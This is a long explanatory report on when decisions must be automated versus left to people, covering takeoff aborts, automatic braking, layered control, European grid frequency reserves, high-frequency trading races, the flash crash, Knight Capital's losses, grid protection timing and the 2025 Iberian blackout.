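Inagaki built a related model for a decision that pilots have almost no time to make, which is whether to abort a takeoff when an engine fails as the airliner accelerates down the runway. The rule depends on V1, the takeoff decision speed, which the crew calculates beforehand from the aircraft's weight, the runway and other conditions. The pilot should abort if the airliner is below V1, but at V1 or above should take off with the remaining engines and then make an emergency landing.

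The rule is simple, but Inagaki explains that the pilot has only one or two seconds to notice the alert, work out what has happened, decide whether to stop, and pull back the throttles. The alert may also be false. A burst tire or a bird strike can feel like an engine failure, and a pilot who can't tell them apart may hesitate. An unnecessary or late decision to stop can send the airplane off the end of the runway. According to the abstract of Inagaki's original paper, such accidents happened every year.

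The model compares the expected losses once an alert has sounded. It allows for false alerts, for pilots who misunderstand or hesitate, and for costs that depend on the situation. Inagaki proved that the decision "should neither be fully automated nor be left always to the pilot". Who should have it depends on the aircraft's speed:

- Far below V1, the pilot should decide. There is still time to judge whether the alert is real, and stopping is relatively safe.
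- When the aircraft is almost at V1 and the pilot might hesitate, the computer should decide, because even a short pause could carry the aircraft past the speed at which stopping is safe.
- In between, the answer depends on the circumstances.

This conflicts with a common aviation principle that a human should always have final authority. Inagaki also proved that giving pilots the decision at all times would require a different display. The words "Engine failure" mean "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, so the pilot has to interpret them under pressure. Inagaki and two colleagues tested a display that showed "Abort" or "Go" instead, but decisions were less accurate with the new display alone than when authority passed between pilot and computer.

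If the rule for passing authority between pilot and computer is complicated, pilots may believe they are in charge when the computer has already taken over, or the reverse. Inagaki describes a 1994 crash at Nagoya in which the pilot had mistakenly set the autopilot to abort the landing. He kept trying to land while the autopilot commanded a climb, and each pushed harder against the other.

### Warning the driver or applying the brakes

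A machine can also warn the person and leave the action to them. *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012) compares automatic braking with a warning for a car whose driver has not reacted to a sudden slowdown ahead. Both require the computer to recognize the danger and notice that the driver isn't braking, but a warning also requires the driver to respond in time. If the computer recognizes the danger 95% of the time and notices the driver's inaction 99% of the time, and 70% of drivers respond in time (all invented figures), automatic braking prevents 94% of crashes and a warning prevents 66%.

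In this model, a warning and automatic braking are equally likely to be triggered by mistake. A needless warning mostly annoys the driver, but needless braking could cause a rear-end crash. A designer can reduce mistakes by having the computer wait for better evidence, although the delay hurts the warning more because it leaves the driver less time to react. The case for automatic braking therefore gets stronger as the designer requires more certainty before the system responds.

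Drivers don't always welcome automatic intervention. In simulator experiments that Inagaki and Sheridan describe, drivers accepted automatic braking when they had failed to brake. They were less willing to accept a system that blocked a lane change they were trying to make, even though it prevented more accidents than a warning did. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest stiffening the steering wheel instead, so that a determined driver can still complete the lane change. However, this also allows the driver to override a correct intervention.

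### Where these calculations break down

The growth-rate formulas assume that engineers know how the process behaves. This is nearly true for a stick, but the X-29's growth rate more than tripled between flight conditions. Leong and Doyle also treat all the delay as a single number. They warn that a single number is not adequate in general for large systems, whose sensors, computers and controls are spread out and have different delays.

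The expected-value models depend on error rates, which are hardest to measure where they matter most. To show with 95% confidence that a machine acts needlessly in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases, engineers would need about 30,000 cases without a false activation. Testing also has to resemble real use, and a supervisor's miss rate can change during a shift.

All of these models also assume that there is no attacker. Unlike an engine failure, an attack can be timed for the moment when the human operator will hesitate. An attacker who knows what triggers an automatic defense can stay just below the threshold, or set it off on purpose so that the false activation does the damage. The author of a computer worm can also choose how fast it spreads. The error rates then depend on what the attacker has learned about the defense, so rates measured before an attack may be badly wrong during one.

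## Dividing control into layers, from milliseconds to days

Supply and demand on a power grid have to match within seconds, and different controllers handle different parts of the job. Devices at the power stations correct mismatches at once, central computers make further adjustments over minutes, and people plan the hours and days ahead, including which power stations will run the next day.

Engineers use *timescale separation*, dividing control into layers so that each layer runs much faster than the one above it. This lets people direct a process that is far too fast for them to control by hand.

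### Why each layer should be several times faster

When an upper layer sets a target and a much faster lower layer moves the process toward it, the process has practically reached the target before the upper layer measures again. The designer of the upper layer can then treat the lower one as settled and ignore how it works. MathWorks, which makes engineering software, therefore recommends designing the lower loop first, then designing the upper loop with the lower one running. Skogestad (2023) argues in *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements* that breaking control into simple parts lets engineers run complex processes with only limited information about them.

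If the layers' speeds are too close, the upper layer reacts to a change that is still under way. People make this mistake with an unfamiliar shower when they turn the tap, feel no difference, turn it further and scald themselves.

A simple model gives an idea of how large the gap should be. Let T_low be the time the lower layer takes to cover 63% of the distance to its target. Let T_up be the time the upper layer would take to remove 63% of an error if the lower layer were instantaneous. When the upper layer keeps adjusting the target for as long as any error remains, the damping of the whole system is:

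ζ = ½ × √(T_up / T_low)

The process overshoots whenever ζ is below 1, which means whenever the upper layer is less than four times slower.

| T_up / T_low | Damping ζ | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.58 | none |
| 4 | 1 | none |
| 1 | 0.5 | 16% |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 44% |

Real loops also contain pure delays, which can make these swings grow, so engineers usually separate the loops' speeds further. APMonitor's *Quiz on Feedforward and Cascade Control* recommends that the lower loop be at least three times as fast as the upper one. Washington University in St. Louis' *Five Rules* recommends at least five times, to keep the loops "from fighting among themselves", and the MathWorks example uses ten.

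A large gap in timescale between layers makes the upper layer slow, but it also lets a few layers cover a wide range. With a factor of ten at each step, five steps lead from one second to about 28 hours. *Sensitivity-conditioning* (2023) proposes a way to design the layers separately without a large gap.

### Goals, plans and corrections

Matni, Ames and Doyle (2024), in *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture*, describe a three-layer pattern that they find in aircraft, robots, power grids and nervous systems:

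- The decision layer is the slowest. It chooses goals, such as which places a robot should visit.
- The planning layer works out a path to the goal and updates it as conditions change.
- The feedback layer is the fastest and simplest. It keeps the machine on the path, and in a walking robot it can recalculate its commands 1,000 times a second or more.

Goals and paths pass down through the layers, and information about how far the machine has strayed from them passes back up. The planning layer often uses a simplified model of the machine so it has enough computing time to look ahead. The feedback layer can use the full model because it deals only with the present.

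Matni and colleagues describe an experiment in which a four-legged robot walked across stepping stones. Its engineers could build the requirement to land on the stones into the planning layer, the feedback layer or both. With the requirement in both layers, the robot missed no stones in 140 steps. It missed five with the requirement only in the feedback layer and six with it only in the planning layer. These numbers are too small to show which layer matters more, but they suggest that using both works better.

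A power grid roughly fits this pattern. The day-ahead schedule sets the goal, central computers adjust the plan, and devices at the power stations provide the fastest feedback.

### Fast and crude, slow and accurate

Human movement relies on a similar division. *Diversity-enabled sweet spots in layered architectures and speed-accuracy trade-offs in sensorimotor control* (Nakahira, Liu and colleagues, 2021) starts from the constraint that a nerve of a given thickness can hold either a few thick, fast fibers or many thin, slower ones that carry more detail.

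The nerve from the inner ear's balance organs has about 20,000 fibers averaging 3 micrometers in diameter, and the reflex it serves moves the eyes after about 10 milliseconds. The optic nerve has about a million fibers averaging 0.6 micrometers, and eye movements guided by vision take about 100 milliseconds. In Leong and Doyle's demonstration, a shaken hand therefore starts to blur at one or two shakes a second, while shaking the head causes blur only above 20 shakes a second.

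To study both kinds of control together, Nakahira and colleagues built a simple mountain-biking game. Four people turned a steering wheel to stay on a trail that scrolled down a screen. They faced bumps alone, bends alone, or both. A motor imitated the bumps by pushing the wheel for half a second at a time. The players' error with both was roughly the sum of their errors with each alone, although the match was loose (a correlation of 0.57). This suggests that reflexes handled the bumps and vision handled the bends without much interference.

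The game did not test whether two different layers beat two similar ones. That result comes from a mathematical model, in which the smallest possible worst-case error is:

error = ε × (T + 1/(2^R − 1)) + 1/(2^S − 1)

Here ε is the size of the bumps relative to the bends, T is the reflex layer's delay, and R and S are the bits of detail that the reflex and planning layers can send in each time step. The planning layer's delay doesn't appear because a rider sees the bends coming. Either layer can send more detail with a longer delay.

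Under the model's trail settings, with bumps and bends of equal size, the lowest possible error is about 9.8 if both layers must have the same delay and precision. It is about 7.1 if the reflex layer can be fast and crude and the planning layer slow and precise.

On real trails, bumps also shake the rider's head and make the bends harder to see. The game leaves this out, so the two errors might not simply add up in practice. Still, Nakahira and colleagues conclude that adding a fast reflex to a machine can greatly relax the deadline for a slower layer that has more to work out. The slower layer can also be a person.

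### Why the grid's first response can't be human

The current in European grids completes 50 cycles a second, a frequency of 50 hertz (Hz). Large generators turn in step with this frequency. When a power station fails, the others can't raise their output instantly, so the missing energy comes from their spinning rotors, which slow down. The rotors' *inertia* gives the grid's controls time to respond, without any decision by a person or machine.

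Engineers measure inertia by H, the number of seconds for which the energy in the rotors could supply the system's full output. The frequency then initially falls at a rate of:

df/dt = (power lost as a share of system size) × f₀ / (2H)

Here f₀ is the normal frequency. If H is 4 seconds and the grid loses 5% of its power, the rotors lose 1.25% of their energy each second. Their energy is proportional to the square of their speed, so they slow by half that percentage, and the frequency falls by about 0.3 Hz per second. Replacing heavy generators with solar panels and wind turbines can halve H, which doubles this rate.

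The EU's 2017 rules for grid operators (on EUR-Lex) set 0.8 Hz as the largest momentary frequency deviation for Continental Europe. If the frequency fell at a steady 0.3 Hz per second, it would reach that limit in about 2.7 seconds. Drivers take about that long on average to take back control of an automated car, and a power station would need more time to raise its output after an operator reacted.

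A 5% loss is possible on a small island grid, but Continental Europe's rules are based on a sudden loss of only 3,000 megawatts (MW). That is 1% if the grid is carrying 300,000 MW, and the same fall would take about 13 seconds. A person could press a button in that time, but control rooms in more than 20 countries could not find out what had failed and agree on who should make up the loss.

### From seconds to tomorrow's schedule

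The first layer of control consists of *frequency containment reserves*. Power stations and batteries measure the frequency themselves and add power in proportion to the drop, so they don't have to wait for a message. In Continental Europe, when the frequency deviates by 0.2 Hz, they must deliver half of this reserve within 15 seconds and all of it within 30.

Containment can stop the frequency from falling but can't return it to its target, because the extra power lasts only while the frequency is off target. If the reserve responds in proportion to the deviation and reaches its full 3,000 MW at 0.2 Hz, losing a 1,500 MW power station would leave the frequency about 0.1 Hz too low.

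*Automatic restoration reserves* return the frequency to its target. Each area's grid operator runs a computer that combines the frequency error with the difference between planned and actual flows to neighboring areas. The computer keeps adjusting power stations' output until the combined error is gone. This also frees the containment reserves for the next failure.

Suppliers must deliver this reserve in full within 5 minutes, according to *European balancing platforms frequently asked questions* from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. Software that picks the cheapest offers across borders runs every 4 seconds. Rules set the 5-minute deadline, and ENTSO-E (2018) found national limits ranging from 2 to 15 minutes.

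If the problem persists, an operator can call on *manual restoration reserves*, which must be fully active within 12.5 minutes. EU rules give grid operators 15 minutes to restore the frequency.

| Layer | Time | Who or what acts | What comes from above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inertia | Immediate | Spinning rotors | Nothing |
| Containment | Half in 15 seconds, all in 30 | Devices at power stations and batteries | The 50 Hz target and how strongly to respond |
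| Automatic restoration | 5 minutes | Grid operators' computers | Planned cross-border flows and available offers |
| Manual restoration | 12.5 minutes | A human operator, with software to pick the offers | The amount of reserve available |
| Scheduling | A day ahead, with later changes | Traders, power companies and grid operators | Market rules |
| Sizing the containment reserve | At least once a year | Grid operators jointly | The 3,000 MW standard |

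The layers also suit different kinds of mismatch. ENTSO-E (2017) distinguishes sudden equipment failures, random variation, jumps when schedules change on the hour, and forecast errors. A controller fast enough to respond to a failed power station would be poorly suited to correcting for errors in the next day's weather forecast.

The deadline for automatic restoration is ten times as long as the one for containment, but the deadline for manual restoration is only 2.5 times as long as the one for automatic restoration, a smaller ratio than the usual rules of thumb. The comparison is loose, because these are deadlines for delivery rather than measured response times. An operator can also see how much automatic reserve is already on its way and order less manual reserve.

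### Where people sit

Industrial plants have a similar order. *Supervisory control*, a set of lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, puts a manager at the top, then a process engineer, then an operator, and finally the automatic controllers that move the valves. Manual control is still common, according to the slides.

During a grid emergency, manual restoration is the first layer that normally waits for human approval. For the faster layers, people choose targets, settings and limits in advance. Targets include the 50 Hz frequency and the planned flows between areas. Settings determine how much power a station adds for each fraction of a hertz the frequency drops.

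Without limits, a restoration controller can keep calling for power after the problem has ended, because it adds up the error over time and the total keeps growing if its reserves run out. The EU rules require a design that prevents this.

The fast layer is also limited by how long it can last. A battery can respond within seconds but eventually runs empty, so the EU rules require batteries that provide containment to last 15 to 30 minutes at full output in an emergency. In July 2026 national regulators asked the EU's energy regulator to set the exact figure, according to ACER (2026). A longer period would give operators more time to bring in slower reserves but require more battery capacity.

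### When the upper layers use up the lower one

In January 2019, two slow control layers nearly exhausted Continental Europe's containment reserves. ENTSO-E's *Continental Europe Significant Frequency Deviations* (2019) traces the problem to a communication line that failed on the afternoon of January 9, freezing the readings from four power lines between Germany and Austria. The restoration controller of TenneT, a German grid operator, relied on these readings and so miscalculated the balance in its area by up to 1,000 MW.

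The frequency fell by 0.03 Hz on average and sometimes by 0.06 Hz. Containment reserves compensated, as they were designed to, but a deviation of 0.06 Hz ties up about 30% of them, which left less for anything else.

The scheduling layer then caused a problem, because power stations change their output when a new hour's schedule begins, while customers' demand changes more gradually. At 21:02 on January 10, one of these hourly changes pushed the frequency down to 49.808 Hz, a level at which about 96% of the containment reserve is in use. An automatic system in France cut up to 1,700 MW of supply to industrial customers who had agreed to such interruptions, and the frequency recovered. Another large failure at that moment could have forced operators to cut off other customers.

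An upper layer can treat a lower one as settled only if the lower one responds fast enough and has enough power in reserve. Here the layers' speeds were adequate, but both upper layers were drawing on the same supply of power.

The containment reserves also made the fault harder to detect, because they held the average deviation to 0.03 Hz, and the operators' procedure for detecting long-lasting deviations had no criteria for deviations below 0.05 Hz. The operators who monitor the whole grid noticed the problem after about 20 hours, and TenneT corrected it after 44. TenneT's backup reading didn't reveal the fault because it was a copy of the same frozen signal.

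Eurelectric (2019), which represents the electricity industry, objected that the report seemed to blame the market. It argued that the frozen readings were the actual cause and the schedule steps only made things worse. The frozen readings do explain why that evening was unusual, since schedule steps had occurred daily for years. But the step accounted for about 0.13 Hz of the 0.19 Hz drop, so if only the readings were fixed, the steps would still regularly draw down the reserve.

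ENTSO-E's follow-up report, *Long Lasting Frequency Deviations*, concludes that a small lasting deviation is usually harmless by itself but can become dangerous when it coincides with a schedule step or a large failure. The problem continued after 2019. In 2023, Continental Europe missed the EU target of spending at most 15,000 minutes a year (about 3% of the time) more than 0.05 Hz away from 50 Hz, and ENTSO-E attributed this to long-lasting deviations.

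## High-frequency trading

The fastest layers of a power grid have to be automatic because generators start to slow down the moment a power station fails. Some stock-trading loops run in millionths of a second, although nothing physical would break if they ran more slowly.

In *high-frequency trading*, firms use computers to send and cancel orders within tiny fractions of a second. Many of these firms are *market makers*, which offer all day to buy a share at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one. The gap between the two prices, the *spread*, is the market maker's income and a cost to everyone who trades with it.

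### A race for an outdated price

The same share often trades on several exchanges at once, so when its price changes on one, offers on the others are briefly out of date. For example, a market maker on exchange B may be offering 1,000 shares at £10.00 each when the price on exchange A jumps to £10.02.

1. News of the jump reaches several firms' computers at almost the same moment.
2. The market maker's computer sends a message canceling the offer, while its rivals' computers send orders to buy at £10.00.
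3. Exchange B puts the messages in a line and processes them one at a time.
4. If a rival's order is first, the rival gets the shares £20 too cheaply. If the cancellation is first, the offer disappears and the rivals get nothing.

Economists call this *latency arbitrage*, and traders call it sniping. A price change in a related asset can also trigger it. When the price of futures on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, moves in Chicago, firms race to take outdated offers in index funds and other futures around the world.

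A market maker must act before the fastest rival's order arrives, so every firm that speeds up leaves the others less time. Firms have built microwave links between cities, put their computers next to the exchange's and moved trading programs from software into hardware. They commonly measured the race in milliseconds around 2011, and in microseconds (millionths of a second) and even nanoseconds by 2021.

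### What the failed messages showed

Ordinary market data contain completed trades and successful cancellations but not the attempts that came too late, so researchers could see who got a share but not whether anyone else had raced for it. In *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) used a fuller record from the London Stock Exchange, which Britain's financial regulator had obtained under its legal powers. It contained every message between traders and the exchange, including notices that an order or cancellation had failed.

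The data cover 43 trading days between August and October 2015 and contain about 2.2 billion messages for the FTSE 350, an index of the 350 largest companies on the exchange. A single clock timestamped each message at the outer boundary of the exchange's network, where the sender no longer controlled it.

Aquilina and colleagues counted a race when at least two participants went for the same share at the same price, and at least one succeeded and one failed. The messages also had to arrive too close together for the second to be a response to the first. To set that window, they added the exchange's processing time, typically about 150 microseconds, to the fastest reaction they observed from any trading firm, which was 29 microseconds. A person takes about 8,000 times as long as that fastest reaction to click a mouse when a light flashes.

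The average stock in the FTSE 100, the index of the 100 largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. If messages had arrived at random, fewer than four pairs a day would have fallen close enough together to look like a race.

The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds, the time light takes to travel 1.5 to 3 kilometers. The median gap was 46 microseconds, and some much wider gaps raised the average to 79. In about 4% of races, the loser's message reached the exchange first, but random delays inside the exchange let the winner's message overtake it.

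For the average FTSE 100 stock, races took up 0.043 seconds of an eight-and-a-half-hour trading day. About 22% of the index's trading volume took place during those races. Six firms won 82% of the races. Orders from snipers won about 90% of them, and cancellations won 10%.

The average race was worth about half a tick (the smallest possible price change), or roughly £2. In about 20% of races, the winner had a loss one second later. Altogether, winners made about £42 for every £1 million traded on the exchange. Applying that rate to stock markets worldwide gives $4.8 billion for 2018.

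The estimates depend heavily on how close together two messages must be to count as a race:

| Race window | Races a day per FTSE 100 stock | Share of FTSE 350 volume | Worldwide profits, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 microseconds | 297 | 10% | $2.3 billion |
| Main method, usually about 200 microseconds | 537 | 21% | $4.8 billion |
| 3 milliseconds | 800 | 44% | $8.4 billion |

The worldwide figure is rough. It extrapolates from nine weeks of data on one exchange to countries whose markets work differently, and it leaves out bonds, currencies and futures. It also measures the money firms compete for, which mostly passes from market makers to snipers. The waste to society is what firms spend on speed to win that money.

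### How the exchange's rules create the deadline

In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Cramton, Budish and Shim blame the arms race on the design of the exchanges. An exchange accepts orders at any instant and processes them one at a time, in order of arrival. Both practices date from the days of human traders, who could not have exploited a ten-microsecond gap between orders. A computer can rank two messages by arrival time however small the gap.

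One message will therefore be first even if all the firms see the news at the same instant and have identical equipment. With five equally fast firms, the market maker would have only a one-in-five chance of canceling its outdated offer before one of its four rivals buys the shares. Buying faster equipment doesn't solve this, because the rivals can buy it too.

Cramton and colleagues propose *frequent batch auctions*. The exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then match them all at a single price, so arriving first within an interval would no longer matter.

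In the example above, the market maker would usually have time to cancel its offer before the auction. A rival 46 microseconds faster would benefit only if the news came so late in the interval that the rival's order made the auction and the cancellation just missed it. That would happen about once in 2,200 races, or about once every four days for a stock with 537 races a day. If the market maker failed to cancel for some other reason, several rivals would have to outbid one another for the shares. The price would rise toward £10.02, and most of the gain would go to the market maker.

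In a letter to the CFTC, the US futures regulator, the economists Budish, Cramton and Shim add that continuous markets are designed as if computers were infinitely fast. Real exchanges can fall behind when too many messages arrive at once. Such backlogs may have contributed to a sudden swing in the US government bond market in October 2014. A batch auction gives the exchange's computers a fixed interval to catch up.

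The exchange's rules therefore set the deadline in a latency race. The speed of light limits how soon news from Chicago can reach London, but those rules make it costly to arrive ten microseconds later. If all traders waited a tenth of a second, the company whose shares they were trading would be worth the same. But a market maker that waited alone would lose money to every sniper, so for each firm the deadline is as binding as a physical one, and only the exchange or its regulator can extend it.

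Batch auctions every tenth of a second would still be too fast for human traders, who need more than twice that long to react to a light. Nor could people keep up with the messages the exchange handled, which averaged about 150,000 per stock per day. An auction once a minute would give people time to take part, but investors would have to wait for their trades and prices would be up to a minute old.

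### Whether the race makes trading cheaper

Defenders of high-frequency trading reply that fast market makers narrow spreads. A firm that can cancel an outdated offer quickly risks less by making one, so it can charge less. Trading costs did fall as computers replaced people on trading floors. But according to research that Aquilina and colleagues cite, most of the decline came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before firms competed over microseconds. The timing suggests that automation lowered costs, but it is little evidence that the later race did.

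The London data partly support the defenders. When one of the six firms that won the most races had an offer at stake in a race, it tried to cancel about 35% of the time, compared with 8% for other participants. But speed did little to reduce the losses on offers that rivals took. In races, the six firms lost about £170 per £1 million of such trades, and the others lost £193. Outside races, both groups made a small profit.

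The fast firms also used their speed in races mainly to take other people's offers. They took about 80% of the offers taken in races but supplied only 42% of them. Four of the six firms took about five times as much as they supplied. These figures cover only races, so they don't show how much the firms contribute to the market at other times.

To estimate what the race costs investors, Aquilina and colleagues assume that market makers have to recover their losses to snipers by charging everyone else a wider spread. Per £1 million traded outside races, the calculation is:

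possible reduction in trading cost = race profits / spread paid = £53 / £320 ≈ 17%

The reduction would be 7% with the narrowest race window in the table above and 42% with the widest. These are model predictions, since nobody observed the exchange before and after a switch to batch auctions. The model also assumes that competition would pass the whole saving on to investors. Where the tick size already keeps the spread from narrowing, investors might instead be able to trade more shares at the same price.

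Eric Budish helped write both the proposal for batch auctions and the study that measured their likely benefit, so it would be especially valuable for other researchers to replicate the study on other exchanges. For now, the evidence favors keeping automated market makers but ending the speed race. Batch auctions would allow this, because trading programs could still set prices and submit orders.

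### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

Once trading is this fast, some other loops in the market do need speed, including the checks that stop a firm from sending disastrous orders and the halts that interrupt a collapse. Slower trading would relax their deadlines too, but people can't check each order as long as faulty programs can trade in milliseconds.

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, US stock prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. The joint report by staff of the CFTC and the SEC, the US stock market regulator, put much of the blame on an investment firm's automated program for selling 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500). The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. Fast traders raised the volume by passing the contracts back and forth among themselves, so the program sold faster into a falling market. The cause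 remains disputed, and the US government later alleged that illegal orders by the trader Navinder Sarao had contributed.

At 2:45:28 p.m., software at the Chicago exchange paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. According to IFM (2011), a financial education institute, traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trades went through. The software was meant to prevent a chain reaction among stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level. Each sale can push the price low enough to trigger the next.

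The pause began just as the E-mini reached its lowest price of the day, and the price then recovered. This fits the theory that a few seconds without trades let buyers return, but a single event can't rule out that the price would have recovered anyway.

No one at the exchange could have done the software's job, which was to notice that buyers were disappearing, work out that the next trades might set off a chain reaction, and stop them before they went through. The selling firm had much more time. Its program started at about 2:32, so someone watching it had around 13 minutes to switch it off. If the firm had set a price limit before starting the program, no one would have had to react.

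The five-second pause covered only the futures. Many individual stocks kept falling after the E-mini had begun to recover, and some traded for as little as a cent. In June 2010 the SEC approved a rule that applied to every US exchange. According to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), trading in a stock would pause for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. Regulators have since replaced this rule with price bands that move with the stock's price.

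The right length for a trading halt depends on who has to respond during it. Five seconds is plenty for a trading program to send new orders, but a person could do little more than notice that trading had stopped. In five minutes, people can look for news, check their systems and call a colleague. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, members of the two regulators' joint advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well but could be too short if major news broke.

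Halts are also fairly safe to automate. A halt triggered by mistake keeps investors from trading for a while, which can be costly for someone who urgently needs to sell, but it doesn't commit anyone to a bad trade.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of US stock trading, lost more than $460 million on August 1, 2012, because of faulty software. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician installing new code had missed one of the eight servers that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges.

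That server still had an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and orders meant for the new code switched it on. The function originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when an order was complete. Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the function, which now kept sending orders indefinitely. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

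The firm had several chances to prevent or limit the loss:

| Chance to act | Time available | What Knight lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the new code on the servers | Up to five days | A second technician to review the installation |
| Reading 97 automatic emails about the error | 89 minutes before the market opened | Anyone assigned to act on them |
| Enforcing a $2 million limit on the account where the shares piled up | About a second | An automatic block on new orders |
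| Disconnecting the faulty system | 45 minutes, with losses growing | A rule for when to disconnect |

Only the $2 million limit had to be enforced at machine speed. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so nobody could have enforced it by hand. Senior staff saw a large position building up when the market opened, but their monitoring program didn't display the limits, sent no alerts, fell behind when trading was heavy and couldn't stop orders. Knight did have automatic shutdowns for some strategies of one trading group.

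People could still have prevented most of the loss after the market opened. If the loss grew steadily, disconnecting the system after five minutes would have limited it to about $50 million. Instead, Knight's technicians looked for the fault while the system kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function there too. A rule to disconnect first and investigate afterward would have spared them from diagnosing the problem under pressure, which is slow and easy to get wrong.

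US rules already required brokers to have automatic checks that block orders beyond a preset limit. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, without admitting or denying the findings, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under those rules. Comparing an order with a running total is simple arithmetic, but it has to happen before the order goes out. When firms win races by 5 or 10 microseconds, even a short check can make a firm lose some trades, which gives it a reason to check as little as the rules allow.

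Batch auctions would weaken that incentive, but they would not have saved Knight. With an auction every tenth of a second, the faulty servers could still have sent orders to 27,000 auctions in 45 minutes.

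## Power grid protection

A short circuit on the power grid can damage equipment, and it makes nearby generators speed up until something disconnects the fault. If this takes much more than a quarter of a second, the generators may fall out of step with the rest of the grid. A stock exchange could give its traders more time by changing a rule, but this limit is physical and can't be changed that way.

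### From short circuit to open breaker

When lightning strikes a 400-kilovolt (kV) line, an electric arc can form between a wire and its steel tower. The arc keeps burning after the lightning has passed because the line feeds it. The current jumps to several times its normal level and the voltage drops. The times below are typical for high-voltage lines.

Sensors at each end of the line reduce the current and voltage to levels a relay can measure. A *distance relay* divides the voltage by the current to get the impedance, which is roughly proportional to the length of wire between the relay and the fault. If the impedance is less than about 80% of the whole line's, the fault must be on that line, and the relay immediately signals the circuit breaker to open. Because of measurement errors, a fault in the last 20% could look like one just past the end, on a different line. A *differential relay*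 avoids this problem by comparing the currents at the two ends, which should match unless current is escaping in between. Either type takes about 20 milliseconds.

The breaker then pulls its contacts apart. The alternating current keeps flowing between them as an arc until it next passes through zero, which happens every 10 milliseconds on a 50 Hz grid. Opening takes 40 to 60 milliseconds, so the line is dead about 80 milliseconds after the lightning struck. Most faults on overhead lines are temporary, so the breakers usually close again automatically after about a second.

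Sometimes a breaker sticks when a relay signals it to open. If current is still flowing a set time after the signal, a backup relay opens all the neighboring breakers that feed the fault, which clears the fault after roughly 250 milliseconds. If the whole substation's protection has failed, distance relays at the next substations open their own breakers after 400 to 500 milliseconds. Engineers build in these delays because without them the backup relays would cut off healthy lines at every fault, even though the main relays clear the great majority correctly.

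### Why late clearing throws generators out of step

A generator's rotor turns in step with the grid but slightly ahead of it. This lead, called the *rotor angle*, grows with the power the generator delivers, as a spring stretches further under a heavier load. During a short circuit close to the power station, the generator can deliver almost no power, but the turbine keeps driving it, so the rotor speeds up and its angle grows. If the angle grows too large, the grid can't pull the rotor back even after the fault has gone. The generator then falls out of step, which causes violent swings in current, and its own protection has to disconnect it.

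The longest a fault can last without this happening is the *critical clearing time*. It follows from the equation for the motion of the rotor:

(2H/ω) × d²δ/dt² = P_turbine − P_delivered

Here δ is the rotor angle in radians, H is the inertia in seconds and ω is the angular frequency, 314 radians per second at 50 Hz. The two powers are fractions of the generator's rating ("per unit"). If the fault blocks all power transfer, the delivered power is zero and the rotor accelerates at a constant rate of ωP/(2H), where P is the turbine's power. In a time t, its angle therefore grows by ωPt²/(4H). If Δδ is the most the angle can grow before the generator is lost, then:

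t = √(4HΔδ / (ωP))

With H = 5 seconds, Δδ = 0.9 radian (52 degrees), and P = 0.8, the critical clearing time is √(18/251.2), or about 0.27 seconds.

To find Δδ, engineers compare the energy the rotor gains during the fault with the energy the grid can absorb afterward. A value of 0.9 radian fits a generator whose connection can carry slightly more than twice the power it was sending before the fault. Δδ is smaller when the connection is more heavily loaded.

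| How the fault clears | Time | Growth in rotor angle | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main relay and breaker | 0.08 s | 5° | In step |
| Backup for a stuck breaker | 0.25 s | 45° | In step, with 0.02 s to spare |
| Relays at the next substations | 0.45 s | 146° | Out of step |

Even automatic protection can therefore be too late. Just pressing a button when a light comes on takes a person about 0.23 seconds, which would leave 0.04 seconds for the breaker, less than it needs. Doubling the generator's inertia would raise the limit only to 0.38 seconds, because the limit grows with the square root of the inertia. Many faults block only part of the power and leave more time, so engineers simulate real cases instead of relying on the formula.

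### Cutting off some customers to save the rest

If power stations fail and the frequency reserves can't make up the loss, the last defense is *automatic load shedding*. Relays at substations measure the frequency and disconnect blocks of customers as it falls past successive thresholds. In Continental Europe, they disconnect the first mandatory block at 49 Hz and the last at 48 Hz.

If a region with an inertia of 4 seconds breaks away from its neighbors and suddenly has 20% too little power, its frequency initially falls by 1.25 Hz per second. At that rate, it drops from 50 Hz to 49 Hz in 0.8 seconds and would reach 48 Hz after 1.6 seconds. People can decide in advance which neighborhoods to disconnect first, but the frequency falls too fast for them to decide during the event.

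A false activation leaves some customers without power for a while, but failing to act can black out everyone, so it makes sense to let the relays act without approval. But this protection is becoming less dependable. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the American electricity research institute EPRI, finds that over the past five years load shedding has tended to remove less demand than expected in major emergencies. One reason is that a neighborhood with many solar panels may be supplying power to the grid when the relay cuts it off.

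### Oscillations before the Iberian blackout

At 12:33 p.m. on April 28, 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. The blackout affected more than 50 million people and lasted up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in parts of Spain. ENTSO-E set up a panel of 49 experts from European grid operators and regulators, which published its final report in March 2026. The panel's briefing on that report, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), describes this as the first blackout in Europe caused by excessive voltage.

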